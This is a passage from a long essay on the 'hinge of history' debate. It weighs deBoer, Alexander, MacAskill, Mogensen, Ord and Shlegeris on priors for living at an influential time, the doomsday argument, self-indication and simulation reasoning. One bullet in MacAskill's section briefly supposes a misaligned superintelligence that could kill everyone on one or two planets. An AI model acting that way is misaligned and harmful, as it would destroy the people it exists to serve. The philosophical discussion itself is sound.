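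Sandberg and Manheim see the same gap. They think the end of exponential growth would be a kind of hinge of history, but not necessarily a near one. They also point out that a civilization could still change course after it stops growing, perhaps after long reflection about its values. An argument that the end of growth is decisive would need a separate reason to think that choices made before it are irreversible.

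## The argument that we are unlikely to live at a special time

A skeptic can doubt that our time is special without predicting how the future will go. So many people have lived, and so many more may live, that only a small fraction of them can be present at the decisive moment, and far more people than that have believed they were.

### One lifetime in 300,000 years

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), gives a short version of this argument. He was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform human life soon. DeBoer takes our species to be about 250,000 years old, allows it another 50,000, and supposes that Harari lives to 100. The chance that a randomly timed event falls within that life is

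100 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.00033, or 0.033%.

DeBoer gives the figure as 0.33%, which is ten times too high. Correcting it strengthens his argument, and a longer future would strengthen it further.

However, he asked whether a lifetime overlaps the most important *period* in history, and the chance of that depends on how long the period lasts. If it lasts L years, the chance is about (100 + L) ÷ 300,000. That is 0.07% for a period of one century, but 3.4% for one of 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began.

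DeBoer also argues that we tend to think we and our times are special because we experience everything through our own consciousness. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is that humans are not privileged observers of the universe. DeBoer's temporal Copernican principle is that we should presume our own time is not especially important in human history. He accepts that a special time is possible, but wants extraordinary evidence for one. He doesn't see that evidence in recent technology, because he thinks electricity, sanitation and germ theory changed life far more than the iPhone has.

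One of his readers compared this to quoting the accident rate for air travel after a wing has come off the plane. The reader was referring to nuclear weapons, which for the first time let people destroy civilization within an hour. DeBoer's principle allows for such evidence. A more basic objection is that 0.033% is the wrong number to start from.

### Years, people and progress

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had listed among the principle's routine violators, makes this objection. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, first tests the principle on the past. The closest humanity has come to destroying itself, he thinks, was a Soviet false alarm in 1983, within deBoer's own lifetime. That would be a strange coincidence if such dangers were equally likely in every century since the Stone Age. He then distinguishes events by what they are spread evenly over:

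| Spread evenly over | Alexander's example | Chance in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention | 15% |

DeBoer's calculation is right for asteroids, which arrive at the same rate however many people are alive. The 7% figure, the share of everyone ever born who is alive now, applies if each person is equally likely to produce the event. That assumption is reasonable for a playwright but less so for a nuclear war, which was impossible during the lifetimes of most people who have ever lived.

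The 15% figure takes more judgment. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year at deBoer's birth to about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of all growth in output has happened during his life. Alexander thinks proportional gains are a better measure, because a tenfold rise in harvests matters more than an extra 1% on an enormous harvest. He therefore uses logarithms, which reduce the share to about 20%. A similar calculation with productivity gives about 15%, though he says he read the figures off a paper by eye.

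The logarithmic share also depends on where history starts. A share of 20% implies that output began at about $500 billion a year. If output instead began with five million foragers each living on $500 a year, the share is 10%. Alexander allows for errors of this size, saying that framing the question differently could change his results by a factor of two or three.

He then estimates the chance of a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, the scale that defines transformative AI. There have been two such changes, and a lifetime contains about 15% of all progress, so he doubles 15% to get about 30%. This assumes that the next lifetime will bring as much progress as the last, and that great changes arrive at a steady rate as progress accumulates. Two cases also give only a rough estimate of that rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 66% chance per lifetime,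 though even 4% is about a hundred times deBoer's figure.

Alexander's reply convincingly rebuts the idea that a new industrial revolution in our lifetime would be absurdly improbable. It doesn't show that we are likely to live at the most important time of all, because his 7% and 15% are shares of history *so far*. He recognises this problem in the case of an apocalypse. If humanity ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been alive to see it, but the end might instead come after trillions more people have lived. He says he doesn't know how to turn the 7% into a probability that the end will come in our lifetime.

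He also warns against relying on any prior for long. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward has strong evidence of being born there and should no longer rely on that number.

DeBoer has since offered to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, output, wages and inequality (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). If deBoer is right, that will be evidence against an early transformation by AI, but not against one later in the century.

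### A million people out of a trillion trillion

MacAskill includes the future in his count, which makes the argument much stronger. He defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition to help answer whether altruists should give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so people who care equally about all generations have a strong reason to save unless today's opportunities are exceptional.

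Influence in this sense requires knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. MacAskill is therefore arguing against a narrower claim than Karnofsky's claim that we live at an extraordinary time, since we could be among the first people in a galaxy-wide history and still have little idea how to improve it.

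MacAskill examines a version of the hinge of history claim in which we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests interpreting this as being among the top million.

To set a prior, he uses the self-sampling assumption, the rule that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from their reference class (the group of observers they count themselves among). If m people out of n have some property, the prior probability of having it is m/n. Someone in Scotland should therefore start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there.

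MacAskill then estimates the number of people to come. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and a billion people per century would make 10¹⁶ people in that time. If humanity settled 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with as many people around each, there would be 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

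or one in a million trillion. He compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

### Unlikely and fishy

A tiny prior isn't always a reason for doubt. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe the order we see when someone deals the cards face up. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. If one pack in a million is unshuffled and still in perfect order, the odds are about 10⁶² to 1 that this is one of them.

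MacAskill calls a conclusion fishy if it is unlikely in advance and faulty reasoning would easily lead to it. He thinks the belief that we are among the most influential people ever is fishy. Events around us are vivid, while the distant future is unknown and the past is easy to take for granted. People who want the world to do more to prevent extinction, including MacAskill, also have a motive to overstate the danger. He quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

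In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) supposes that in just one of the last hundred centuries, people would have had seemingly strong evidence that they lived at the most influential time when they did not. He thinks this is generous, given the rise of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. Such evidence would then have a 1% chance of appearing at the wrong time, which limits its Bayes factor to about 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

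This limit is reasonable when the evidence is a general sense of living in momentous times, which many generations have had, but less reasonable when the evidence is something no earlier generation had, such as the existence of weapons that can destroy civilization.

In the later chapter, MacAskill asks how strong the evidence would have to be. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about

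0.1 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 10 million.

The case that we live at a special time rests on two views. One is that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall if we survive. The other is that some technology, most likely AI, will soon let whoever controls it fix the values that govern the rest of history. MacAskill says that the arguments for both are informal and have had little scrutiny from outsiders. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill doesn't see how the arguments could be three million times as strong as such a trial.

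He also considers the weaker claim that our time is very influential but not the most influential. He replies that if a more influential time is coming, altruists should save their resources for it. That is a good answer for someone deciding when to give money, but Karnofsky's claim can be true even if a later century is more important than ours.

### Early, on one planet and growing fast

MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in ways that should raise the probability. If humanity spreads to the stars, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilization with many planets. While we have only one, a single disaster could kill everyone, each person's resources are a larger share of the total, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else at once. He thinks this calls for a major update, but gives reasons not to overstate it:

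- The yearly risk of a major asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million, and even such a collision probably wouldn't kill everyone.
- People who study extinction risk mostly worry about AI, and a misaligned superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could probably do so on two.
- Humanity may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and in the solar system for longer, so many later generations may share our advantages.

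He gives less weight to the fact that earlier people have more of the future left to affect. The first person who ever lives has only about twice as many people after her as the person in the middle.

He thinks fast economic growth is the best argument that our time is unusually influential. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to reach an invention on which the whole future depends. Growth at anything like today's rate can't last 10,000 years, as the calculation about atoms in the galaxy shows. So if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within these 10,000 years. But this argument gives no reason to favour our century over the next few dozen. Rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

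If the 10% is spread evenly over 100 centuries, each century gets 0.1%. In 2019, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

### A tiny prior and a massive update

In an exchange with MacAskill about the chapter, Gregory Lewis objected that a final probability of around 0.1% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Reaching 0.1% from a prior of 1 in 100 million takes a Bayes factor of 100,000. If informal arguments can't supply a factor of more than 100, the final probability should be no higher than 1 in a million.

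MacAskill replied that he did mean something like 0.1%, and that the enormous update comes from the facts that we are early, live on a single planet and are in a period of rapid growth. Lewis answered that these considerations are informal too. If they can justify more than half of the update from the prior to a substantial probability, it is unclear why arguments about AI couldn't justify the rest. People who believe we live at the hinge of history also already know that we live on one planet. MacAskill gets his tiny prior by setting that knowledge aside, so he then has to update on it. Lewis also pointed out that MacAskill's possible priors differ by ten orders of magnitude, which should make the final figure far more uncertain than it appears.

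MacAskill agreed that it may be better to start from an overall judgment and treat the low base rate as a reason to lower it. But he disagreed that the separation was unfair, because some responses, such as suspecting that we live in a simulation, make sense only once we notice how improbable our situation is.

Lewis's objection seems right. Once we count facts that nobody disputes, the probability that this century is the most influential starts near 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky reaches the same figure by counting the centuries in which expansion might begin. Raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of about 110, which is still strong evidence but far weaker than a factor of 10 million. Part of the gap arises because the larger factor is for being among the million most influential people who ever live, rather than for living in the most influential century. A million people are only about one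 in 8,000 of those now alive, so even if this is the most influential century, most people in it won't be among that million.

### If the future may be short

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that MacAskill changed the meaning of the hinge claim. For Parfit, we live at the hinge because our survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will follow us. If we knew that version was true, we would know that humanity survives, and reducing the risk of extinction would not be urgent.

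Mogensen therefore replaces the assumption of a vast future population with a vast *expected* population, which someone who fears early extinction can accept. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. It is tempting to say that the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is 1/E(N), where E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. But the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/n for each possible population n, and we have to average those probabilities:

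prior = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

The two formulas can give very different answers. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, which makes N equal to 7,700. Suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people follow, so that N is about 10¹⁸. Then 1/E(N) is about 10⁻¹⁸, while

E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × (1/7,700) + 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The possibility of a short future raises the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude, to about 1 in 77,000. The effect is larger if we compare centuries instead of people. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential of those remaining, because it may be the only one.

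The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of the increase comes from the case in which nobody follows us. The probability that we are both among the most influential and followed by a vast population is still about 10⁻¹⁸. MacAskill had already said, in a correction to his 2019 post, that he meant to discuss this combined claim.

The relevant version depends on why someone thinks this century is decisive. Someone who wants to prevent extinction doesn't assume that humanity will survive, so Mogensen's version is enough for them. Someone who thinks AI will soon permanently set the values of a populated galaxy is predicting a vast future, so Mogensen's correction helps them only if the galaxy's inhabitants fall outside our reference class.

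### A prior that favours early times

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord objected to dividing the probability evenly over the whole future. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and if either happens early, it prevents any later one. He therefore thinks the prior should be higher for earlier centuries than for later ones.

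Ord used Laplace's law of succession, which assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in each period and that every value of that chance is equally likely. If n periods pass without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near zero and one and changes the result to 1/(2n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's law or 1 in 4,000 under the Jeffreys prior. But Ord thinks we should count lives instead of years. He estimates that the next century is then equivalent to about a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to 5% or 2.5%.

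MacAskill replied that Ord was calculating the probability of an event, whereas he was asking who has the most influence. Exactly one person must be the most influential, so the probabilities for everyone should add up to 1. With three people, Laplace's rule gives a total of only

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4.

By the same rule, the first person ever born should think there is a 50% chance that nobody will ever be stronger than she is, even if she knows that billions will follow. The answer also depends on where we start counting, for example with our species or with the first mammals.

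Ord said that he would use the rule where an early event prevents later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will live in the future, but not for strength. He also thought that MacAskill's method proves too much. If the prior probability of living at the decisive time is one in many millions, then extinction or a lock-in this century must be almost impossible, and we would know this without studying nuclear weapons, diseases or AI.

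Ord acknowledged that his prior has a difficulty too. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is only 1 in 2,001. MacAskill suggested that this is a strong reason to think such events are rare.

Even so, a little confidence in Ord's approach makes a large difference. Suppose we start by giving it a 10% weight, and give the rest to a model in which the decisive event is almost certainly far in the future. Human history so far is 20 periods long when counted in lives, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 21 chance of reaching this point without the event. Since the event has not happened, the weight on Ord's approach falls to about 0.5%. The chance of the event in the next century is then about 0.5% × 1/22, or roughly 1 in 4,000. That is low, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 100 million.

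In the chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He agrees that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but wants to treat this as evidence instead of building it into the prior. He had told Ord that he would understand if someone preferred to build it into the prior. Either way, someone who accepts that being early matters can't use 10⁻¹⁸ as the final estimate of how probable our position is.

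### Learning more later

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on any prior. He thinks influence has been rising, mainly because knowledge has grown. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival, and held moral views that we now find appalling. Such a person would have done better to pass resources on to us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Since our own science and ethics still have large gaps, MacAskill expects our descendants to be more influential than we are.

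Mogensen argues that MacAskill mostly compares us with people in the past, and says little to show that their influence was already rising from one era to the next. Mogensen also argues that if the argument works, it implies that we are more influential than anyone before us, which is itself improbable under the self-sampling assumption.

Mogensen mainly objects that the line between direct spending and investment is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's values through religious institutions as direct spending. The trend MacAskill describes also doesn't show whether it is better to spend or save, because the good we can do by investing may have risen just as fast as the good we can do directly.

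Another problem is that, if the people who believe in an early lock-in are right, later generations may know far more than we do and still be unable to use that knowledge, because someone will already have made the decisive choices. A long record of rising influence can't rule this out, since nobody in that record lived after a lock-in.

### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill now gives much more weight to the possibility that we live at a special time. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explains that in his work on the hinge of history he forecast from base rates and expected broad trends to continue. Another approach is to forecast from a detailed understanding of how something works, even if it implies a break with the past. He says he has informally compared the two approaches since writing the original article, and that the second better predicted the spread of COVID-19, the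 arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI.

He also argues that the next five or ten years "really are a special time" because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, and he expects unusually fast progress while it lasts. He admits that expert forecasters with good track records generally don't share his views.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly. MacAskill's recent work follows from this argument. He discusses proposals for getting through the transition to superintelligence safely in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026. His 2026 articles listed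 on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page include work on the character of AI systems and on projects to prepare for human-level AI.

In the 2025 interview he is more confident in the kind of reasoning he once thought too unreliable to overcome a low prior, and he thinks the evidence about AI is much better than when he wrote the original article. He doesn't withdraw the self-sampling assumption or give a new probability that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live.

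## Whether we are as early as we appear

MacAskill's prior is low because a vast number of people may live after us. If they do, we are extraordinarily early, whether or not we are also influential. In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that our earliness is the real surprise. He thinks it quite plausible that some early period of a long history has great influence over the rest. Once we know that we live in the early part, it isn't so strange that our own time is influential.

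Shlegeris supposes that about a tenth of all humans so far are alive today. If so, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. (The share is closer to 7%, which makes the ratio about 14.) Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we live in the most influential century should therefore demand almost as much evidence that we are this early.

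In *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, a discussion under the post, a commenter called Lukas worked through an example. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live. A random person has a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being among the 10 billion most influential and a 10⁻⁸⁹ chance of being among the 100 billion earliest. By Bayes' rule,

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10⁻⁹⁰ ÷ 10⁻⁸⁹ = P(early | influential) ÷ 10.

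The size of the future cancels out of the calculation. If there is a 50% chance that one of the most influential people is also one of the earliest, an early person has a 5% chance of being among the most influential. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise that chance to 50%.

MacAskill, who already counted earliness as strong evidence of influence, found it striking that earliness is much stronger evidence than arguments about when AI will arrive. Another commenter found this comparison confusing, because bacteria have outnumbered humans by more than 10²⁴ to one, which makes the fact that we are human stronger evidence still. Nobody needs to consider that fact before studying AI. But our earliness is open to dispute, unlike our being human. Everyone can agree that roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, but we are early only if vastly more are still to come.

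### Why early times might be influential

Shlegeris gives several reasons to expect early times to matter, whether or not we live in one. The first humans were few and vulnerable to disasters such as volcanic eruptions, so they could easily have died out. If humanity later settles the universe, most of its civilization will be in places that can never again interact with Earth, and no single disaster could destroy it all. Technology may also create a temporary period of danger, which any lasting civilization has to survive. Below a certain level of technology, nobody can destroy the world, and at some higher level people may be able to permanently reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing.

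The arithmetic of survival supports him. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the average risk of extinction per century can be no higher than about

ln 2 ÷ 10⁷ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸,

which is 1 in 14 million. If the risk this century is even 0.1%, it is more than 10,000 times the average. So anyone who expects such a long future, and thinks nuclear weapons pose even a small danger, should already believe that centuries like ours are very rare.

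This doesn't show that our century is the most influential of the early ones. The first 100 billion people include everyone since the Stone Age, and the next few thousand years will also be early in a history lasting a billion years. Shlegeris himself expects the year when someone builds the first superintelligence to be more influential than the year he was writing. One commenter said that very early people are also unusually likely to be among the *least* influential.

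Shlegeris also argues that the low prior on early people being exceptionally important counts against MacAskill's case for saving. If money can grow exponentially over long periods, early savers are exceptionally important too, because they have far better opportunities to do good than most people who ever live. MacAskill leaves investment out of his definition of influence, but the self-sampling assumption applies to any property, including being unusually well placed to invest.

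### The doomsday argument

Being early would be so surprising that perhaps we are not early at all. Shlegeris thinks that anyone who insists our time is unexceptional must conclude that the future is small, that we live in a simulation, or that we are badly confused, perhaps because we are dreaming or insane.

The best-known argument for a small future is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, the physicist behind the hard-steps model, proposed in 1983 and the philosopher John Leslie later championed. Suppose that each of us is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, and that about 100 billion have lived so far. There is a 95% chance that a random draw falls outside the first 5% of the total. If ours does, the total N must satisfy

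N < 100 billion ÷ 0.05 = 2 trillion.

At today's birth rate, the total number of humans ever born would reach 2 trillion in about 15,000 years. By the same reasoning, there is a 50% chance that the final total will be below 200 billion, a number we would reach in less than 800 years.

These figures depend on who counts as human. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts our birth rank at about 50 billion, which would halve the limit, and notes that the same person can run the calculation for both *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*. If digital minds fill the galaxy but don't belong in the count, the argument doesn't limit their number.

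The simple calculation also ignores everything else we know. The physicist Carlton Caves illustrated this with the example of a stranger at her fiftieth birthday party. The same kind of reasoning gives a 95% chance that she will live for between 1.3 and 1,950 more years, but anyone who knows about human lifespans can make a much better estimate.

A more careful version starts with a prior and treats our birth rank as evidence. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, compares a short future, in which 100 billion humans ever live, with a long one, in which 100 trillion do. Suppose other evidence makes us 95% confident in the long future, so the odds in its favour are 19 to 1. A random person is 1,000 times less likely to have our particular birth rank, which he takes to be 60 billion, if the total is 1,000 times larger. The odds therefore become

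19 × 1/1,000 = 0.019,

and our confidence in the long future falls from 95% to about 1.9%.

### The self-indication assumption

Very few people accept this conclusion, as Mogensen acknowledges. One way to avoid it is to adopt the self-indication assumption, the rule that we should take our own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine creates ten people or 10,000. Under this assumption, someone who learns that the machine created her should think the larger number 1,000 times as likely as the smaller.

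The long future in Mogensen's example contains 1,000 times as many people as the short one, so our existence multiplies its odds by 1,000. Our birth rank then divides them by 1,000:

19 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 19.

This brings us back to 95%. If the assumption is right, the small number of people who came before us is no reason to doubt that a vast number will follow. MacAskill accepts the assumption and agrees that it neutralises the doomsday argument.

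*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that a principle that defeats the doomsday argument is no use if it gives unacceptable results elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks self-indication gives such results. In his example, physicists have narrowed the possible laws of nature to two theories, one implying a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times more. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because her own existence already makes the theory with more observers almost certainly true. Most people think she is presumptuous.

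In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2002), Ken Olum defends the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion as long as the theories seem about equally likely before anyone considers the number of observers. She would be wrong if the theory with the larger universe started with a probability low enough to offset its extra population. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) finds her presumptuous for a different reason, namely her certainty that every other theory with many observers is false. If the experiment ruled out the larger universe, she could suspect that some third theory was true.

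In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković finds several arguments for self-indication flawed or at best inconclusive, and says that opponents of the doomsday argument need another response to it. But the doomsday argument is presumptuous too. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) calls this the same problem in the opposite direction, since the doomsday argument makes people extremely certain about distant places they have never observed. In the simple calculation, the chance that 10²⁴ people will ever live is about 100 billion divided by 10²⁴, or 1 in 10 trillion, and it would be remarkable if we could learn that much about the future of space travel by counting births.

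### Importance instead of birth rank

Mogensen thinks a second doomsday argument, based on our importance instead of our birth rank, works even if the self-indication assumption refutes the original. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to her would make to the value of human history.

Suppose 10 billion people live during a period when humanity could destroy itself or secure its future, and nobody else is as important. They make up 10% of everyone who ever lives if the future is short and 0.01% if it is long. A random person is again 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if the future is short, so learning that we are important should reduce our confidence in the long future, just as learning our birth rank did.

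One would expect self-indication to cancel this too. Mogensen replies that something else has already used up the cancellation, namely each person's knowledge that "I am here now", at a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether the future is short or long. A random person is 1,000 times likelier to be at that particular spot if the future is short. Knowing this also settles that we live before anyone who exists only in the long future, so our birth rank adds nothing. But it doesn't settle that we are more important than those later people. Our importance is therefore further evidence, and the odds become

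19 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.019.

The extra factor of 1/1,000 is doubtful. Everyone who ever lives can truthfully think "I am here now", so the thought hardly seems to be evidence of a short future. We can instead count the people who share our whole situation, who live in the dangerous period and can affect what happens. On Mogensen's assumptions there are 10 billion of them in either future, so self-indication cancels the shift exactly as before.

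MacAskill cites the paper for a more modest point, which still holds. The self-indication assumption can restore our confidence in a long future, but it leaves open whether we are among the most influential people in it.

Mogensen leans towards thinking that we have far less power over the long-run future than we suppose, though he doesn't insist that we are doomed. Perhaps our efforts are lost in complex networks and slow institutions, and we can do no more about today's risks than a herd of triceratops could do about an approaching asteroid. We would then be unimportant, but Karnofsky would still be right that we live near the start of an enormous history. Such powerlessness is easier to believe of an ordinary voter than of the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm.

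### Simulations and the reality of the stars

Bostrom's simulation argument accepts that a vast future is possible but denies that we can be confident of living before it. Civilizations with enormous computing power could simulate people in earlier times, and if those people were conscious, they might have experiences just like ours. If there are n of them for every real person in our apparent position, and we can't tell which we are, the chance that we are real is

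1 ÷ (n + 1).

If there are 1,000 simulated people for each real one, our chance of being real is about 0.1%. The argument fails if no civilization becomes able to run such simulations or if none wants to, though Shlegeris finds a lack of interest relatively implausible. A commenter on his post explained that self-indication doesn't automatically cancel this argument, because simulations add people who see what we see.

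Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that skepticism about when AI will arrive does little to avoid the conclusion that we live at a wild time. To avoid it, he thought, one realistically probably has to reject the possibility that the stars are real and that humanity can spread to them. He expected that people who happily accept that they aren't the most influential humans ever would react very differently if told that good skeptical reasoning made it pretty certain the stars don't exist. He admitted that the issue is muddled, because most people in the discussion already accepted a simulation-like argument that most observers like us are wrong about being able to settle the stars.

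Christiano is right about confident denial. But someone who only thinks a wild time is unlikely has an easier option. They can accept that the stars are real and within reach but expect humanity to die out before getting there.

That makes a small future the least wild of Shlegeris's three possibilities, because being roughly the 100 billionth of 2 trillion people would not be unusual. But it would be wild to be nearly certain that humanity will die out that soon, and the doomsday argument is too disputed to justify that confidence.

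If we were living in a simulation, we would also not really be early, but the world would be far stranger, because even the sky might be part of a computer program. In Garfinkel's terms, this replaces temporal wildness with structural wildness, so it would not satisfy someone looking for a normal world.

It is harder to explain away our apparent earliness by saying we are confused about our situation, because such confusion would undermine the reasoning that leads us to suspect it. We think we are surprisingly early because astronomy and engineering suggest that a vast future is possible. Someone who is dreaming has no reason to trust either, or to be surprised. The simulation argument has a milder form of this problem, since our estimates of how much computing a civilization could do come from the physics we observe.

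### Acting as if our position were real

In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, ofer replied to Garfinkel that what we should do matters more than what we should believe. In ofer's example, Alice finds herself elected president of the United States. She reasons that she is much more likely to be delusional than to be president, and wonders whether to do the job or try to recover from the delusion.

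Suppose one American in a million falsely believes he or she is president. That makes about 340 deluded people for one real president, so Alice, who believes she is president, has about a 0.3% chance of being right. Yet the citizens want everyone in her situation to act as president, because little happens if the deluded ones try, while the country has no functioning president if the real one refuses. Acting is the better policy as long as the good a real president does by acting is more than 340 times the harm each deluded person does.

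The same reasoning applies to simulations. A commenter on Shlegeris's post proposed choosing one policy for everyone who seems to be in our position, real or simulated, and adding up its consequences. If the future is ten times larger, it may contain ten times as many simulations of us, which makes each of us about a tenth as likely to be real. But the people who really are early then influence ten times as much, so the two effects largely cancel.

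This is a good answer to worries about simulations, because a simulated person who acts as if the future depended on her probably does little damage. It is less convincing as an answer to the worry that we are simply mistaken about our place in history. The people in Ofer's example who wrongly believe they are president are harmless because nobody obeys them. But when Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his was the one moment in 10,000 ages, the ruler had an army he could use to act on that advice.

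## Whether the strangeness of every view lowers the burden of proof

The listener suspects that Karnofsky is fooling himself, and Karnofsky answers that every other view of the future is wild too. He concludes that strangeness alone can't defeat the claim about AI. This follows only if the wildness of the alternatives is a reason to suspect him less. Garfinkel doubted that it is such a reason in a comment on Karnofsky's essay two days after it appeared.

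### Three probabilities behind the suspicion

Garfinkel took the listener's doubt to be the same as MacAskill's charge that belief in the hinge of history is fishy. He said that the charge depends on three probabilities:

- *e*, the chance that someone makes a mistake when thinking about their place in history
- *r*, the chance that someone who has made no mistake believes they live at the hinge
- *b*, the chance that someone who has made a mistake believes it

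The value of *e* depends on how often such reasoning goes wrong, and *b* on how far the errors lean towards the hinge. The value of *r* depends on how likely we were to live at the hinge and be able to recognise it. By Bayes' rule, the share of believers who are mistaken is

eb ÷ (eb + (1 − e)r).

If 20% of people make a mistake, 5% of those people conclude that they live at the hinge, and *r* is one in a million, there are 12,500 mistaken believers for every correct one.

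Garfinkel couldn't see how the wildness of other futures changes any of these numbers. It would be wild if interstellar travel began 100,000 years from now, but that wouldn't make people today any better at judging their place in history. He did consider that if every belief about the future is equally grand, perhaps intellectuals have no special bias towards the hinge, and *b* is low. He rejected this because believing the hinge will come within one's own lifetime is psychologically very different from believing it will come between 100,000 and 200,000 years from now. That seems right, since few people would feel flattered by the importance of a century so far away.

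### A tenfold difference in wildness

Garfinkel also pointed out that futures can be wild to different degrees. If wildness matters to what we should believe, it could matter a lot that one future is ten times wilder than another. His example was the prediction about self-replicating robots mentioned earlier, in which the robots also build structures around the galaxy's stars to power octillions of digital minds. This prediction felt much less wild to him if the process began a few hundred years from now instead of within thirty.

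Another commenter, Ardenlk, had made a similar point on the day the essay appeared. Ardenlk wrote that a future in which nobody explores space for 100,000 years would be less wild by some amount, which could be enough to make someone prefer the conservative view.

Suppose that wildness measures how improbable a future is in advance. Two wild futures can still have prior odds of ten to one, just as someone with ten lottery tickets has ten times the chance of someone with one. Evidence that fits both futures equally well leaves those odds unchanged. So even if all views are wild, it doesn't follow that they deserve similar treatment. Garfinkel admitted that he didn't know how to measure wildness, and doubted that it matters to belief at all. Some of the difference he felt may come from detail, because each extra claim about robots, stars and minds makes the whole prediction less likely. Karnofsky's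 view leaves most of those details open.

### Christiano's three hypotheses

Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel the same day. The listener starts with two hypotheses: either the argument that we live at the hinge is mistaken, or we do live at the hinge. Christiano said that Karnofsky's essay replaces these with three:

- The argument that we live at a wild time is mistaken.
- We live at a wild time, but the argument that this is the hinge is mistaken.
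- We live at the hinge.

The middle hypothesis now looks weak to Christiano because it requires both a flaw in an argument and a wildly improbable time. The view that the argument for a wild time is mistaken requires only the flaw, while the view that we live at the hinge requires only the improbable time, though a slightly more improbable one.

We can test this by writing out the odds. Let *w* be the prior probability of a wild time, and *h* the chance that this century is the hinge if the time is wild. Let *f* be the chance that the case for the hinge would look as convincing as it does even if it were wrong. If the case would certainly look this convincing when true, the odds of the hinge against a wild time without it are

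wh : w(1 − h)f = h : (1 − h)f.

A person who already accepts that we live at a wild time can't cite the improbability of such a time against someone who adds that this century is the hinge, because that improbability counts equally against both views. This supports Christiano's main point.

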